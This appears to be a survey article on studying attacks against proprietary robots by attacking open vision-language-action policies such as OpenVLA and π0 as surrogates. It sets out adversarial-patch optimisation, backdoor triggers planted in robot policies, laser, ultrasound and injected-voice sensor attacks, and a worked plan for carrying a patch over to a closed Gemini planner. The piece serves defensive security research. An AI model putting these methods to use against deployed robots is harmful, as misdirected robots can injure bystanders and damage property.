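# Open Robot Policies as Research Proxies for Attacks on Proprietary Robots

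## Open policies, proprietary robots and the idea of a transferred attack

A robot policy is the program that computes a robot's next movement from sensor data. In many general-purpose robots, the policy is now a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Neural networks that process images can fail when someone places a specially designed pattern in view, and VLAs have the same weakness. Security researchers study such attacks to learn how a robot might fail before an attacker can exploit the weakness.

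Most of this research uses open policies, models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour) anyone can download. OpenVLA, Octo and π0 are the usual choices. The robots whose failure would matter most are mainly proprietary humanoids and two-armed machines meant to work near people. Their makers withhold the weights and often the design. Outsiders cannot compute an attack directly on these systems and may not be able to obtain the robots at all, so researchers attack an open model and use the result to draw conclusions about the closed one.

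Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) complained in *Octo* that the public had no access to the largest general-purpose robot models. Weeks later, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) wrote in *OpenVLA* that existing VLAs were closed, with little visibility into their architecture, training or data. Both teams released their own models so that other roboticists could adapt them, not to provide stand-ins for commercial robots.

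### From camera image to movement

OpenVLA is the simplest VLA to follow from input to output. It takes one camera image, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, and a person's instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot". Two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, each divide the image into 256 small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers. OpenVLA then joins their outputs, combining SigLIP's features, which carry more of the scene's meaning, with DINOv2's, which carry finer spatial detail.

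The projector, a small network, then converts those lists into the form in which a language model receives words. Kim and colleagues describe it as having two layers, while *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a later reworking of the same model, describes three. Because the policy is open, anyone can check the number by looking at the weights. The language-model backbone, here the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then processes the image and the instruction as a single sequence.

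The action head turns the backbone's result into movement commands. OpenVLA has no separate network for this and uses the language model's own vocabulary. Each command consists of seven numbers, which tell the robot how to shift and turn its gripper and whether to open or close it. For each number, Kim and colleagues took the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data and cut it into 256 equal bins, so that each bin has the width

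$$w = \frac{q_{99} - q_{1}}{256}.$$

They then replaced the 256 least-used tokens (word fragments) in Llama's vocabulary with these bins. The model outputs a movement the way it would output a short phrase, and it produces about six movements a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

This pipeline is differentiable, so an attacker who has the weights can calculate how a small change to any pixel would raise or lower the probability of each movement. The attacker can then adjust the image and repeat the calculation until the policy produces the wrong movement.

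A VLA's encoder and backbone usually come from an existing vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. Developers continue training this model, called the VLA's ancestor model, on recorded robot demonstrations. *OpenAI-Platform* (2026) lists Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, PaliGemma, Prismatic and SmolVLM among the common ancestors. They range from 500 million to 7 billion parameters, and most have between 2 and 4 billion.

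### OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and Octo

| Policy | Ancestor model | Parameters | How actions come out | Actions per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | 7 billion | Tokens, 256 bins per number | 1 |
| π0 | PaliGemma | 3.3 billion | Flow matching, 10 steps | 50 |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma | Close to π0 | A text subtask, then flow matching, 10 steps | 50 |
| Octo | None | 27 or 93 million | Diffusion | A short chunk |

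Kim and colleagues trained OpenVLA on 970,000 robot episodes from Open X-Embodiment, which pools demonstrations from many laboratories. They found that retraining the vision encoder was crucial to performance, so OpenVLA's encoder differs from the public SigLIP and DINOv2. On 29 tasks, OpenVLA beat RT-2-X, a closed Google model with 55 billion parameters, by 16.5 percentage points, so open policies were not necessarily weaker than closed ones in 2024. Many later models build on OpenVLA (*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, replaces the token output with a small network that emits continuous numbers. Two attack studies "on OpenVLA" may therefore concern rather different action heads.

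The company Physical Intelligence built π0 around a separate head. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, joined PaliGemma, an open Google model with 3 billion parameters, to a new "action expert" of 300 million. The expert works by flow matching, which refines random noise into a trajectory over several steps. It begins with 50 random actions, estimates in which direction they should move, shifts them a tenth of the way, and repeats this ten times:

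$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \delta = 0.1.$$

Here $A^{\tau}$ is the half-finished set of actions, $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction, and $o$ is the observation, which consists of two or three images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. Because the starting noise differs each time, the same disturbance in the image can produce different motions. The robots in these experiments carried out 16 or 25 of the 50 actions before the next prediction, so new images could not affect the motion for 0.5 to 0.8 seconds at a time.

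With π0.5 the instruction takes a longer route. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, had the model first write a subtask in words ("pick up the plate") and then produce actions for it. If $\ell$ is the instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ the subtask and $a$ the actions, then

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\; \pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell).$$

A tampered instruction can affect movement only through the subtask. The camera images enter both factors, so a tampered scene can affect movement through the subtask and also directly.

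That description fits the model in the paper better than the downloadable one. Physical Intelligence (2025) published code and weights for π0 in February 2025, and weights for π0.5 followed. But Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the page for a widely used version, warns that the release left out subtask prediction and action tokenization and includes only the flow-matching part. An attack on those weights is not a test of the two-stage system that Black and colleagues evaluated in real homes, so a study should state which of the two it used.

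Ghosh and colleagues built Octo around a purpose-built transformer instead of fine-tuning a vision-language model. T5-base, an existing text encoder with 111 million parameters (evidently not counted in the figure of 93 million), processes the instruction, and a few shallow convolution layers pick out local patterns in the images. The transformer, trained on 800,000 robot episodes, combines the two. A small head then uses diffusion, a method related to flow matching, to remove noise from a random vector until a short run of actions remains. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) draws the same contrast between Octo and OpenVLA, which it classes as an adapted vision-language model.

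This makes Octo a useful comparison. If one attack defeats both OpenVLA and Octo, a shared vision-language base model cannot be the reason, because Octo was not built on one. But both models were trained on Open X-Embodiment, and Kim and colleagues adopted Octo's weighting of the individual datasets for OpenVLA. Black and colleagues also included the whole collection in π0's training. Any similarity among the three models may come from this shared robot data, and a commercial model trained on its maker's own recordings may not have that similarity.

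### The layers of a proprietary robot

A VLA is one part of a commercial robot. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family is among the better documented examples. Parada (2026) introduced it on 30 July 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

Its planning layer is an embodied reasoning model, which interprets scenes and plans for the robot but does not move the joints itself. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model is based on the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash. It accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain how the text becomes motion. A developer registers a VLA or a navigation program as a tool, and the reasoning model calls that tool with an instruction, follows progress on video, and retries the step if it fails. In an example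 from the previous generation, described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), the planner is told to pack a suitcase for London. It consults the itinerary and the weather forecast, then passes on an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".

The VLA sits below the planner. Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids, including Apptronik's Apollo 2, while the smaller Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 runs on the robot's own computer. Google makes the planner available to developers generally but restricts both VLAs to selected partners.

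Components further down involve no language. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends that robot builders surround the VLA with low-level controllers, which plan collision-free motion and manage balance and force, and with safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Builders may not follow these recommendations, so a researcher has to check each machine.

The last two components of the stack are the network and the firmware. Developers reach the planner over the network, which can delay a command or carry a false one. Firmware, the built-in software of motors and sensors, ultimately controls what the joints do. An intruder can attack either without tampering with a model, which is one reason evidence about VLAs covers only part of a robot's security.

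Some of the protection in such a stack comes from a neural network. Hansen and Xu report that the planner halted a humanoid when a person was near and let it resume once the area was clear. Because the planner detects people in camera footage, an attack on images might affect it as well as the VLA. On the page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which concerns the 1.5 generation, Google DeepMind cautions that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The new planner's model card rules out safety-critical uses. An attack on images cannot override an emergency stop wired into the hardware.

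Google also attacks its own models. The Gemini Robotics Team describe a procedure in which one model creates hostile instructions, edited images or moving obstacles, a Gemini Robotics model must handle them, and a third model grades the response. Outsiders can read the results but cannot repeat the tests with access to the model's weights.

Other makers also seem to pair a planning model with a VLA, an arrangement that SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes as common in humanoids. Figure AI's VLA, Helix, controls arms, hands, torso and individual fingers in real time, according to *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (2025). An attacker who knows this still does not know which vision encoder Helix uses or what checks its commands pass through. A researcher has to answer the same questions separately for humanoids from 1X,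 Tesla and Unitree, because the answers cannot be inferred from Google's design or Figure's.

### The vocabulary of attacks

The victim of an attack is the model or robot on which it is finally tried. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the victim's weights and internal calculations, and black-box if not. An attacker without this access can develop the attack on another model, the surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim. Most studies of open policies are white-box with respect to the surrogate, but the claim that matters for proprietary robots is about black-box attacks.

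The adversarial patch is the standard example: a small printed or pasted image, optimised to make a model fail when it appears in the camera's view. In its simplest form the attacker looks for

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L\big(f_S(x \oplus_t p,\ \ell),\ a\big)\big].$$

The attacker pastes a patch $p$ into many camera images $x$, under varied positions and lighting $t$, and adjusts it to maximize the error, measured by $L$, between the correct action $a$ and the action that the surrogate $f_S$ outputs given the instruction $\ell$. The formula does not include the victim, so if $p^{*}$ defeats the victim too, the two models must have something in common that the patch exploits. Much of the research on transfer is about identifying it.

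Researchers usually measure the damage on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. Its four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, vary the layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes its task, and the failure rate is the remainder. LIBERO is easy to run and repeatable, and Physical Intelligence's release includes a version of π0 already fine-tuned for it. But policies compared on LIBERO have often been trained on the same simulated demonstrations, which gives them one more thing in common. The score also records only whether the robot completed the task, so an arm that stops and an arm that swings into a bystander's space each count as one failure.

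### Four links from an open policy to a closed robot

A researcher who attacks OpenVLA and draws a conclusion about a commercial humanoid relies on four claims: that the attack works on the open policy, that the attack itself causes the effect, that the effect carries over to the closed model, and that it survives the rest of the robot. Each claim presupposes the ones before it, so the chance that the whole chain holds is a product of conditional probabilities,

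$$P = P(\text{works})\; P(\text{causes} \mid \text{works})\; P(\text{carries over} \mid \text{works, causes})\; P(\text{survives} \mid \text{all three}).$$

Someone who gives each factor 80 per cent, which is generous, ends up at 41 per cent for the chain.

A patch may change the open policy's predicted action for a single image without making the robot fail its task, because the policy receives a new image moments later and corrects itself. Evidence that an attack works therefore has to come from complete attempts at a task, preferably on a physical robot with a printed patch, where glare and viewing angle can interfere with the attack.

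Controls are needed to show that an attack caused a robot's failures, because robot policies often fail without being attacked and any object placed in front of a camera hides part of the scene. In a hypothetical example, a policy completes 70 per cent of its tasks normally, 45 per cent with a patch of random noise in view and 40 per cent with the optimised patch. The total drop is 30 points, but the optimisation accounts for only 5 of them. Without the noise patch, which serves as a random-patch control, the other 25 points could be mistaken for an effect of the optimisation.

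Outsiders have the least information about the step to the closed model. The victim may have a different base model, action head and cameras. OpenVLA uses a single external camera view. The robots running π0.5 had four cameras, three of which provided input for the actions, so a patch that fills one view may be absent from the others. Some relationships between open and closed models are publicly documented. Google DeepMind bases its on-device VLA on the Gemma family, and PaliGemma contains a Gemma language model. However, belonging to the same family does not necessarily mean sharing weights, and the model card gives no details about the vision encoder, which is the first component to process the patch.

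The effect of a bad VLA command depends on the robot. In the π0.5 experiments, Black and colleagues sent the model's target positions to simple controllers that tracked them with no further trajectory planning or collision detection, so a corrupted output would become a corrupted movement. On a robot built to Google DeepMind's recommendations, the same output would have to get past a motion planner that avoids collisions, limits on force, and a reasoning model that can detect a failed step and order another attempt. These layers are better suited to stopping a violent swing than a gentle mistake, such as putting the wrong bottle in the bag, which breaks no physical limit.

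A failed transfer does not mean the closed robot is safe. If a patch made for OpenVLA leaves a humanoid unaffected, the result applies only to that patch and that surrogate. A patch made with a closer surrogate might work, and an attacker who goes through the planner, the network or the firmware does not need one.

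## Choosing a policy or robot to test with limited access

A researcher's access to a target limits what a study can measure, and therefore what it can claim. With a policy's weights, the researcher can calculate gradients, the pixel-by-pixel sensitivities that white-box attacks exploit. A model on its maker's servers returns only outputs. With a finished robot, the researcher may be able to record only its behaviour.

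*When Alignment Fails* (2025) defines a black-box attacker on VLAs as one who can still see the model's outputs, which may be discrete actions, continuous trajectories or scores. Most outsiders would see less than this on a commercial humanoid, because its motor commands stay inside the machine. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) restricts the attacker differently, allowing use of only the opening part of a rollout.

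The table lists the options from most to least accessible. The costs are rough planning estimates that exclude salaries, except where the text below names a source.

| Option | Approximate cost | What a researcher can measure | Rules that apply | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights in simulation | $2,000–4,000 for a graphics card, or a few dollars an hour to rent one | Gradients, outputs, simulated behaviour | The model's licence | The attack works on this policy in this simulator |
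| Open weights on an SO-101 arm | A few hundred dollars more | The same, plus physical behaviour | The model's licence, local safety rules | The attack survives printing, lighting and motion on this arm |
| Shared or remote robot | Staff time, sometimes a fee | Gradients of the researcher's own policy, recorded behaviour | The host's rules | The effect appears on a robot the researcher did not set up |
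| Closed reasoning model by API | About a cent per query | Text answers | The provider's terms | The attack changes how the planner reads a scene |
| Closed VLA by tester programme | No public price, plus a robot | Actions, physical behaviour | The programme's agreement | The attack works on this closed VLA with this robot |
| Purchased commercial robot | About $5,000 to well over $100,000 | Usually behaviour only | Sale contract, software licence, computer-misuse law | The attack works on this product with this software version |

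### Open weights, in simulation and on a cheap arm

Simulated tests of open policies need little equipment. In *Phantom Menace*, a study of attacks on robot sensors, Lu, Chen and colleagues ran four policies on an Nvidia 4090, a consumer graphics card. They fine-tuned the policies on a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory. A small laboratory can rent such a card for the few hours it needs.

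Gradients also make negative results more informative. If a long gradient-based search finds no patch that works, the researcher has some evidence that the policy resists patches of that kind. If a black-box search finds none, the search may have been too weak.

Licences for open models generally allow security testing, but their terms differ, and a policy may also inherit conditions from the model it was built on. The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, lets anyone modify and redistribute a model. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) announced on 11 November that the weights of Praxis-1, a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts video and actions together, were open under this licence. By Runway's figures, the model completed 46.2 per cent of 1,200 episodes on Nvidia's RoboLab-120 benchmark, more than any open-weight VLA. At two bytes per parameter, its weights need about 54 gigabytes,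 over twice the memory of a 4090 graphics card, so smaller groups may have to keep using older models.

π0.5 is the newest model for which Physical Intelligence has officially released weights. The company's code repository, *openpi*, holds π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a variant that produces actions as tokens. The company offers access to its newer models through its own servers. exla-ai's *OpenPIE-0.6* is a third-party implementation of the later π0.6, with downloadable weights. An attack on those weights tests exla-ai's model, and a researcher would need separate evidence that Physical Intelligence's own π0.6 behaves the same way.

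Testing on a real arm adds conditions that a simulator leaves out or simplifies, such as camera noise and a patch that bends. The SO-101 is a small hobby-grade arm with five joints and a gripper. It is too light to do much harm, but policies often fail on it without any attack. Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 on the SO-101 and reported that success rates rose from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent as the developers supplied more training data per task. On the Dexmate, a more capable robot, the same model's success rate rose from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent. An attack's effect is harder to measure when the policy already fails half its attempts, so a researcher with a cheap arm should choose easy tasks and collect enough demonstrations before starting.

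### Robots that someone else runs

A laboratory without a suitable robot can ask another group to run the tests, or submit a policy to a shared evaluation site. If the policy is open, the researcher can still compute its gradients, and can also observe how it behaves on a better robot. However, the host decides which tests to allow, and an evaluation service built to compare policies may have no procedure for taping a printed patch to a table.

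If the host's robot sends its images to a computer the researcher controls, the researcher can paste the patch into each image before the policy processes it. This digital attack shows whether a real arm recovers from corrupted commands, but not whether a printed patch would have the same effect. The host has to agree in advance, because the attack may drive the robot into the table.

### Closed models through an API or a tester programme

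Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's embodied reasoning model, is the easiest part of a proprietary robot system to test. Parada announced that developers can use it through Google AI Studio. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists its public model code. A second version handles continuous audio and video, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*. Google's enterprise platform limits access to participants in an early-access programme.

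The price is low. CloudPrice's *gemini robotics er 2 preview* lists $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a test with $N$ queries costs

$$C = N\,\frac{2\,t_{\text{in}} + 10\,t_{\text{out}}}{10^{6}} \text{ dollars},$$

where $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens per query. A query with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out comes to just under one cent. Longer reasoning raises the output count.

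For that money, the researcher gets text answers, such as an object's position or whether a robot has finished a step. A patch might change any of these answers. A study of ER 2 therefore supports claims about how the planner interprets a scene, but claims about a robot's motion would require testing the VLA underneath.

The terms of service matter more than the price. An April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids users to reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the service, including model weights, or to bypass its protective measures. A May 2026 summary by ConductAtlas, *gemini api terms of service*, reports the same ban on reverse engineering. Sending the model a photograph that contains a patch does not look like extraction. Training a substitute on thousands of the model's answers, a standard way to build a surrogate for a black-box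 model, could well count as replication. Testing whether the planner still refuses dangerous instructions comes close to what the clause on protective measures forbids, and a researcher should get Google's written permission first.

ConductAtlas also reports that Google may use content from its unpaid service to improve its products. A researcher with unpublished attack images therefore has reason to use the paid service. The maker of a hosted model can change it between tests, so researchers should send clean and attacked images to the same model version on the same day.

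Access to Google's VLAs is much narrower. According to its model card, which links to an application, Google DeepMind distributes On-Device 2 "only to Trusted Testers". Parada describes the larger Gemini Robotics 2 as available to early-access partners. On-Device 2 takes images, text and the robot's joint readings and returns movement commands as numbers, so a tester could compare the commands with and without a patch before letting the robot move. Although the model runs on the tester's own hardware, the tester may not be able to read its weights or calculate gradients.

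A tester programme also gives the maker some influence over the research. The agreement may restrict security tests or require approval before publication. If makers approve reassuring results more readily, the published results will make their robots look more secure than they are. A study done under such a programme should state who controlled publication.

Physical Intelligence has offered another route to a closed VLA since October 2026, when its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) opened a waiting list for a beta service. Customers upload demonstrations, fine-tune one of the company's latest models and run it over the network. A researcher could use the service to study transfer by fine-tuning the open π0.5 and a newer closed model on the same demonstrations, then testing a patch made for the open model on the closed one. The company reports that some early users had trouble with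 network connections. A delayed command can make an arm miss its target just as a patch can, so the researcher would have to log delays and compare attacked and clean runs under similar conditions.

### A robot bought on the open market

Buying a robot gives the most direct evidence about a product, because the test includes its cameras, controllers, speed limits and safety stops. It also gives the least insight into causes. If a patch doesn't change a humanoid's behavior, the tester can't tell from outside whether the patch failed to affect the vision encoder, input from the other cameras outweighed it, or a controller blocked the resulting movement.

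A researcher who owns a robot may still face legal limits on what they can do with it. The software usually comes under a separate licence, national laws differ on bypassing technical protections, and any cloud service the robot contacts belongs to someone else. A researcher who finds a flaw should report it to the maker and allow time for a repair before publishing. The results should state the software version, since an automatic update can change the target partway through a study. The experimenter also needs a clear floor, a tested emergency stop and distance from the robot, which add work to every rollout.

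### What the attack papers test

The most accessible option has shaped the literature. The tally below draws on three searches of a preprint server for adversarial and backdoor attacks on VLAs, and on a few leads from earlier reading. It is a convenience sample and may be incomplete.

Adversarial attacks change what a trained policy perceives. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses natural-looking patches, *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) makes faint changes to small parts of the image, and *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) uses a patch that disrupts the policy's internal representations. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. The trigger is a slightly altered reading of the robot's starting pose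 in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) and a visual cue in *BadVLA* (2025). *AttackVLA* (2025) adds its own backdoor, BackdoorVLA, meant to produce a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, ran BadVLA and two other backdoors, GoBA and DropVLA, on one LIBERO task.

| Attack | Surrogate | Victim | Simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
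| Lu and colleagues | None | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST | LIBERO | Franka arm |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | OpenVLA in white-box tests | OpenVLA | LIBERO | Franka arm |
| *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks* | – | – | LIBERO | None |
| Xu and colleagues | – | Several VLAs | LIBERO | – |
| *BadVLA* | Poisoned policy | Same policy | LIBERO | – |
| GoBA, in *TMT* | Poisoned policy | Same policy | LIBERO | – |
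| DropVLA, in *TMT* | Poisoned policy | Same policy | LIBERO | – |
| BackdoorVLA, in *AttackVLA* | Poisoned policy | Same policy | – | – |
| TabVLA, in *AttackVLA* | Poisoned policy | Same policy | – | – |
| *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* | Poisoned policy | Same policy | – | – |

A dash marks a detail that the tally leaves unclassified. The counts exclude four papers from the same searches because the tally does not classify their targets. *UniTexture* (2026) covers adversarial textures, and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers adversarial objects. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) and *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cover steering a robot towards another task or path.

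All seven rows that list a simulator list LIBERO, although for the three backdoors that TMT ran, the entry reflects TMT's test, and the original studies may have used other simulators as well. Only two rows list individual policies. Both include OpenVLA, which fits its reputation as the default target, but two rows are too few to support a percentage. Both real robots are Franka arms, which are standard in research laboratories and cost tens of thousands of dollars. No row lists a proprietary VLA as the victim.

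Six of the ten attacks are backdoors, in which the attacker corrupts a policy and then triggers the fault in that same policy, so the surrogate is also the victim. Such work may matter a great deal to a company that installs a downloaded open model on its robots. It is almost irrelevant to a humanoid whose maker trained its own model, unless the attacker could also tamper with that maker's data or weights.

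### Measuring on hardware and multiplying in simulation

Real robots are slow to test, and simulators leave out much of what happens in a real camera. Lu and colleagues tried to address both problems with a design called Real-Sim-Real. They record how an attack affects a real sensor, reproduce that effect in simulation, test the attack there on a large scale, and then try the settings they found on a physical robot.

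They chose eight known attacks, six on cameras and two on microphones, that use light, lasers, sound or electromagnetic interference. The attacker needs no surrogate, because the disturbance affects the sensor and does not depend on the model behind it. For attacks that add light to the scene, the simulated image is a sum,

$$I_{\text{attacked}}(x,y,t) = L_{\text{ambient}}(x,y,t) + L_{\text{malicious}}(x,y,t),$$

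and for those that distort the picture it is a transformation $F$ of the original:

$$I_{\text{attacked}}(x,y,t) = F\big(L_{\text{ambient}}(x,y,t)\big).$$

For laser blinding, the team shone a laser into a camera, recorded the resulting pattern and added it to LIBERO's images with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for weak, medium and strong attacks. They also recorded projected images and the microphone's response to inaudible sound. For the other camera attacks, they used simulation methods or effects from earlier publications, or a model of the blur, so the "real" first step is more direct for some attacks than for others.

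The simulator made a broad comparison practical. Six camera attacks at three strengths, plus two microphone attacks, gave 20 conditions. Testing these across four policies and four LIBERO suites gave 320 attacked combinations. For the physical tests, the team used a Franka Panda with one camera facing the table and another on the wrist. They recorded an hour of demonstrations of a single block-moving task for fine-tuning, then ran each policy ten times under each attack and ten times without one, for a total of 360 attempts.

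Lu and colleagues conclude that the physical results closely match the simulated ones. Their data support this for the microphone attacks, but much less for the camera attacks. The table compares their simulated and real success rates. The simulated rates are given as a range over the four suites, with camera attacks at full strength. With no attack, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 8 of 10 real attempts and π0 in all 10.

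| Attack | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real | π0, simulated | π0, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | 6–88% | 0/10 | 24–78% | 0/10 |
| Light projection | 81–98% | 1/10 | 77–98% | 1/10 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 90–99% | 0/10 | 81–99% | 6/10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 27–96% | 0/10 | 45–95% | 0/10 |
| Laser colour strips | 52–95% | 0/10 | 40–96% | 3/10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 9–91% | 0/10 | 31–83% | 1/10 |
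| Blocked voice command | 10–98% | 7/10 | 5–28% | 0/10 |
| Added voice command | 0–7% | 0/10 | 57–92% | 9/10 |

Light projection barely affected π0 in simulation, but the real arm completed only one of ten attempts. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent, well below the lowest simulated figure. The microphone attacks probably match better because speech reaches the policy as text, and a wrong instruction is much the same text in a simulator as in a laboratory. An image of a real scene under a projector contains reflections and exposure changes that a weighted sum does not reproduce. The gap may also come from the block-moving task and the hour of training data, which differ from LIBERO.

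Real-Sim-Real is still a sensible way to use one scarce robot, as long as the researcher treats the last step as a test of the simulator and reports where the simulator fails. Here the simulator poorly predicted how well a policy would withstand a camera attack. A team that stopped after the 320 simulated combinations would have concluded that π0 was largely resistant to projected light.

Behavioural tests like these also reveal little about causes. Lu and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT follow added voice commands because they have language-model backbones, unlike π0. But π0 is built on PaliGemma, which also contains a language model. They also suggest that a module in OpenVLA-OFT strengthens the instruction's influence on visual features. This is more plausible, and someone with the open weights could test it by removing the module.

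### The case for convenient targets, and against

Other researchers can exactly repeat an experiment that uses an open policy in a common simulator. They can download the same weights, run the same tasks and check whether an improvement comes from the new method or from an easier test. Xu and colleagues released their code, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* could compare its patches with earlier ones on the same model and suites.

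Gradients let researchers search for the worst case, which is why *When Alignment Fails* includes a white-box attacker. Testing in simulation also avoids the risk of injury, as the ethical statement in *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* notes about its own experiments, which were all simulated. In Lu and colleagues' physical tests, by contrast, the arm dropped objects and collided with its surroundings.

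Results from whichever model was easiest to obtain may not apply to others. Lu and colleagues' simulations show how much this can matter. Under medium ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's success rate fell to between 0 and 0.2 per cent, while π0's stayed between 73 and 97 per cent. Researchers who tested only OpenVLA would have concluded that medium blur disables VLAs. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, which descends from OpenVLA but also uses a wrist camera and joint readings, was 97 per cent on one suite and 36 per cent on another.

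Researchers also keep studying old models because they are convenient. OpenVLA dates from 2024, and commercial developers have moved on to newer models. Runway's partners have run Praxis-1 on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. If companies like these put an open model into their products, its weights would be part of the target system instead of a proxy for it, and testing them directly would be possible and useful.

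The objection is strongest against studies that test only one policy. OpenVLA on LIBERO is still good for developing a method and checking it against earlier work. But a study that makes claims about VLAs in general also needs at least one victim with a different ancestor and action head, preferably one the researcher did not choose for its weakness.

### An example with one graphics card and one arm

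Suppose a laboratory owns a 24-gigabyte graphics card and an SO-101 arm and wants to know whether a patch made for one policy affects others, including a closed model.

The laboratory could choose π0 as the surrogate. Its weights take up about 7 gigabytes, which leaves room for calculating gradients. Claims about π0.5 are more complicated because its public release lacks the subtask stage, a problem π0 avoids. The first victim could be OpenVLA-OFT, which descends from a different model and produces its actions in a single pass instead of refining noise. Lu and colleagues ran both policies on the same type of graphics card the laboratory has, so it can check its LIBERO results against theirs before using the arm. The laboratory would rent a larger card for fine-tuning and record separate demonstrations for each policy, so that shared demonstrations could not explain why an attack transfers.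 The policies would still have some training data in common, because both models were trained on Open X-Embodiment.

The laboratory needs to decide how many attempts to make. Assume that OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 80 per cent of the time with a random-patch control in view, and that the laboratory wants to detect a fall to 50 per cent with the optimised patch. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of attempts per condition is about

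$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 39,$$

with $p_1 = 0.8$, $p_2 = 0.5$ and their average $\bar{p} = 0.65$. Ten attempts, the number in many robot studies, would not do: 8 successes against 5 is a difference that chance produces about a third of the time. Forty attempts for each of two policies under three conditions (no patch, noise patch, optimised patch) makes 240 rollouts, or eight hours of work at two minutes each.

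Gemini Robotics ER 2 could serve as the second victim. The laboratory photographs 100 arrangements of the table under the same three conditions and asks four questions about each picture, such as where the cup is and whether a hand is near the gripper. The resulting 1,200 queries cost about $11. The laboratory develops the patch entirely on π0 and sends Google's model only finished photographs, so it does not need to reconstruct the closed model from its answers.

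If the optimised patch affects both victim models more than noise does, the laboratory can report that a patch made for π0 lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on an SO-101 and changed a stated share of ER 2's answers about still images. These results would not show that the patch would misdirect a robot running Gemini. To test that, the laboratory would need access to Google's VLA. It could reasonably apply next to the On-Device 2 tester programme, since Google has already run that model on the same type of arm.

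## Testing whether an attack moves from one open policy to another

A researcher can estimate whether an attack on one open policy would work on a closed one by testing it on a second open policy. If the attack fails, the researcher can inspect the second policy's internals to look for the reason, which would not be possible with a commercial robot.

"Transfer" has several meanings in these papers. *FreezeVLA* (2025), which describes images that make a robot stop moving, uses it mainly to mean that one image works under many instructions. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses it for a patch that works on unfamiliar tasks, against victims fine-tuned from the same public weights as the surrogate. To learn whether an attack would work on a robot whose model has a different origin, researchers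 need a surrogate and a victim from different model families.

### Patches aimed at the action output

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, were among the first to design adversarial patches for VLAs. Their best-known attack, UADA (Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack), works through OpenVLA's 256 bins. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so pushing the output into the next bin would hardly disturb the robot. UADA instead finds the end of the permitted range that lies farther from the correct value, $y_{\text{far}}$, and pulls the output towards it. Choosing the single most probable bin would block the gradient, so the attack uses an average weighted by the probability $p_b$ of each bin $b$:

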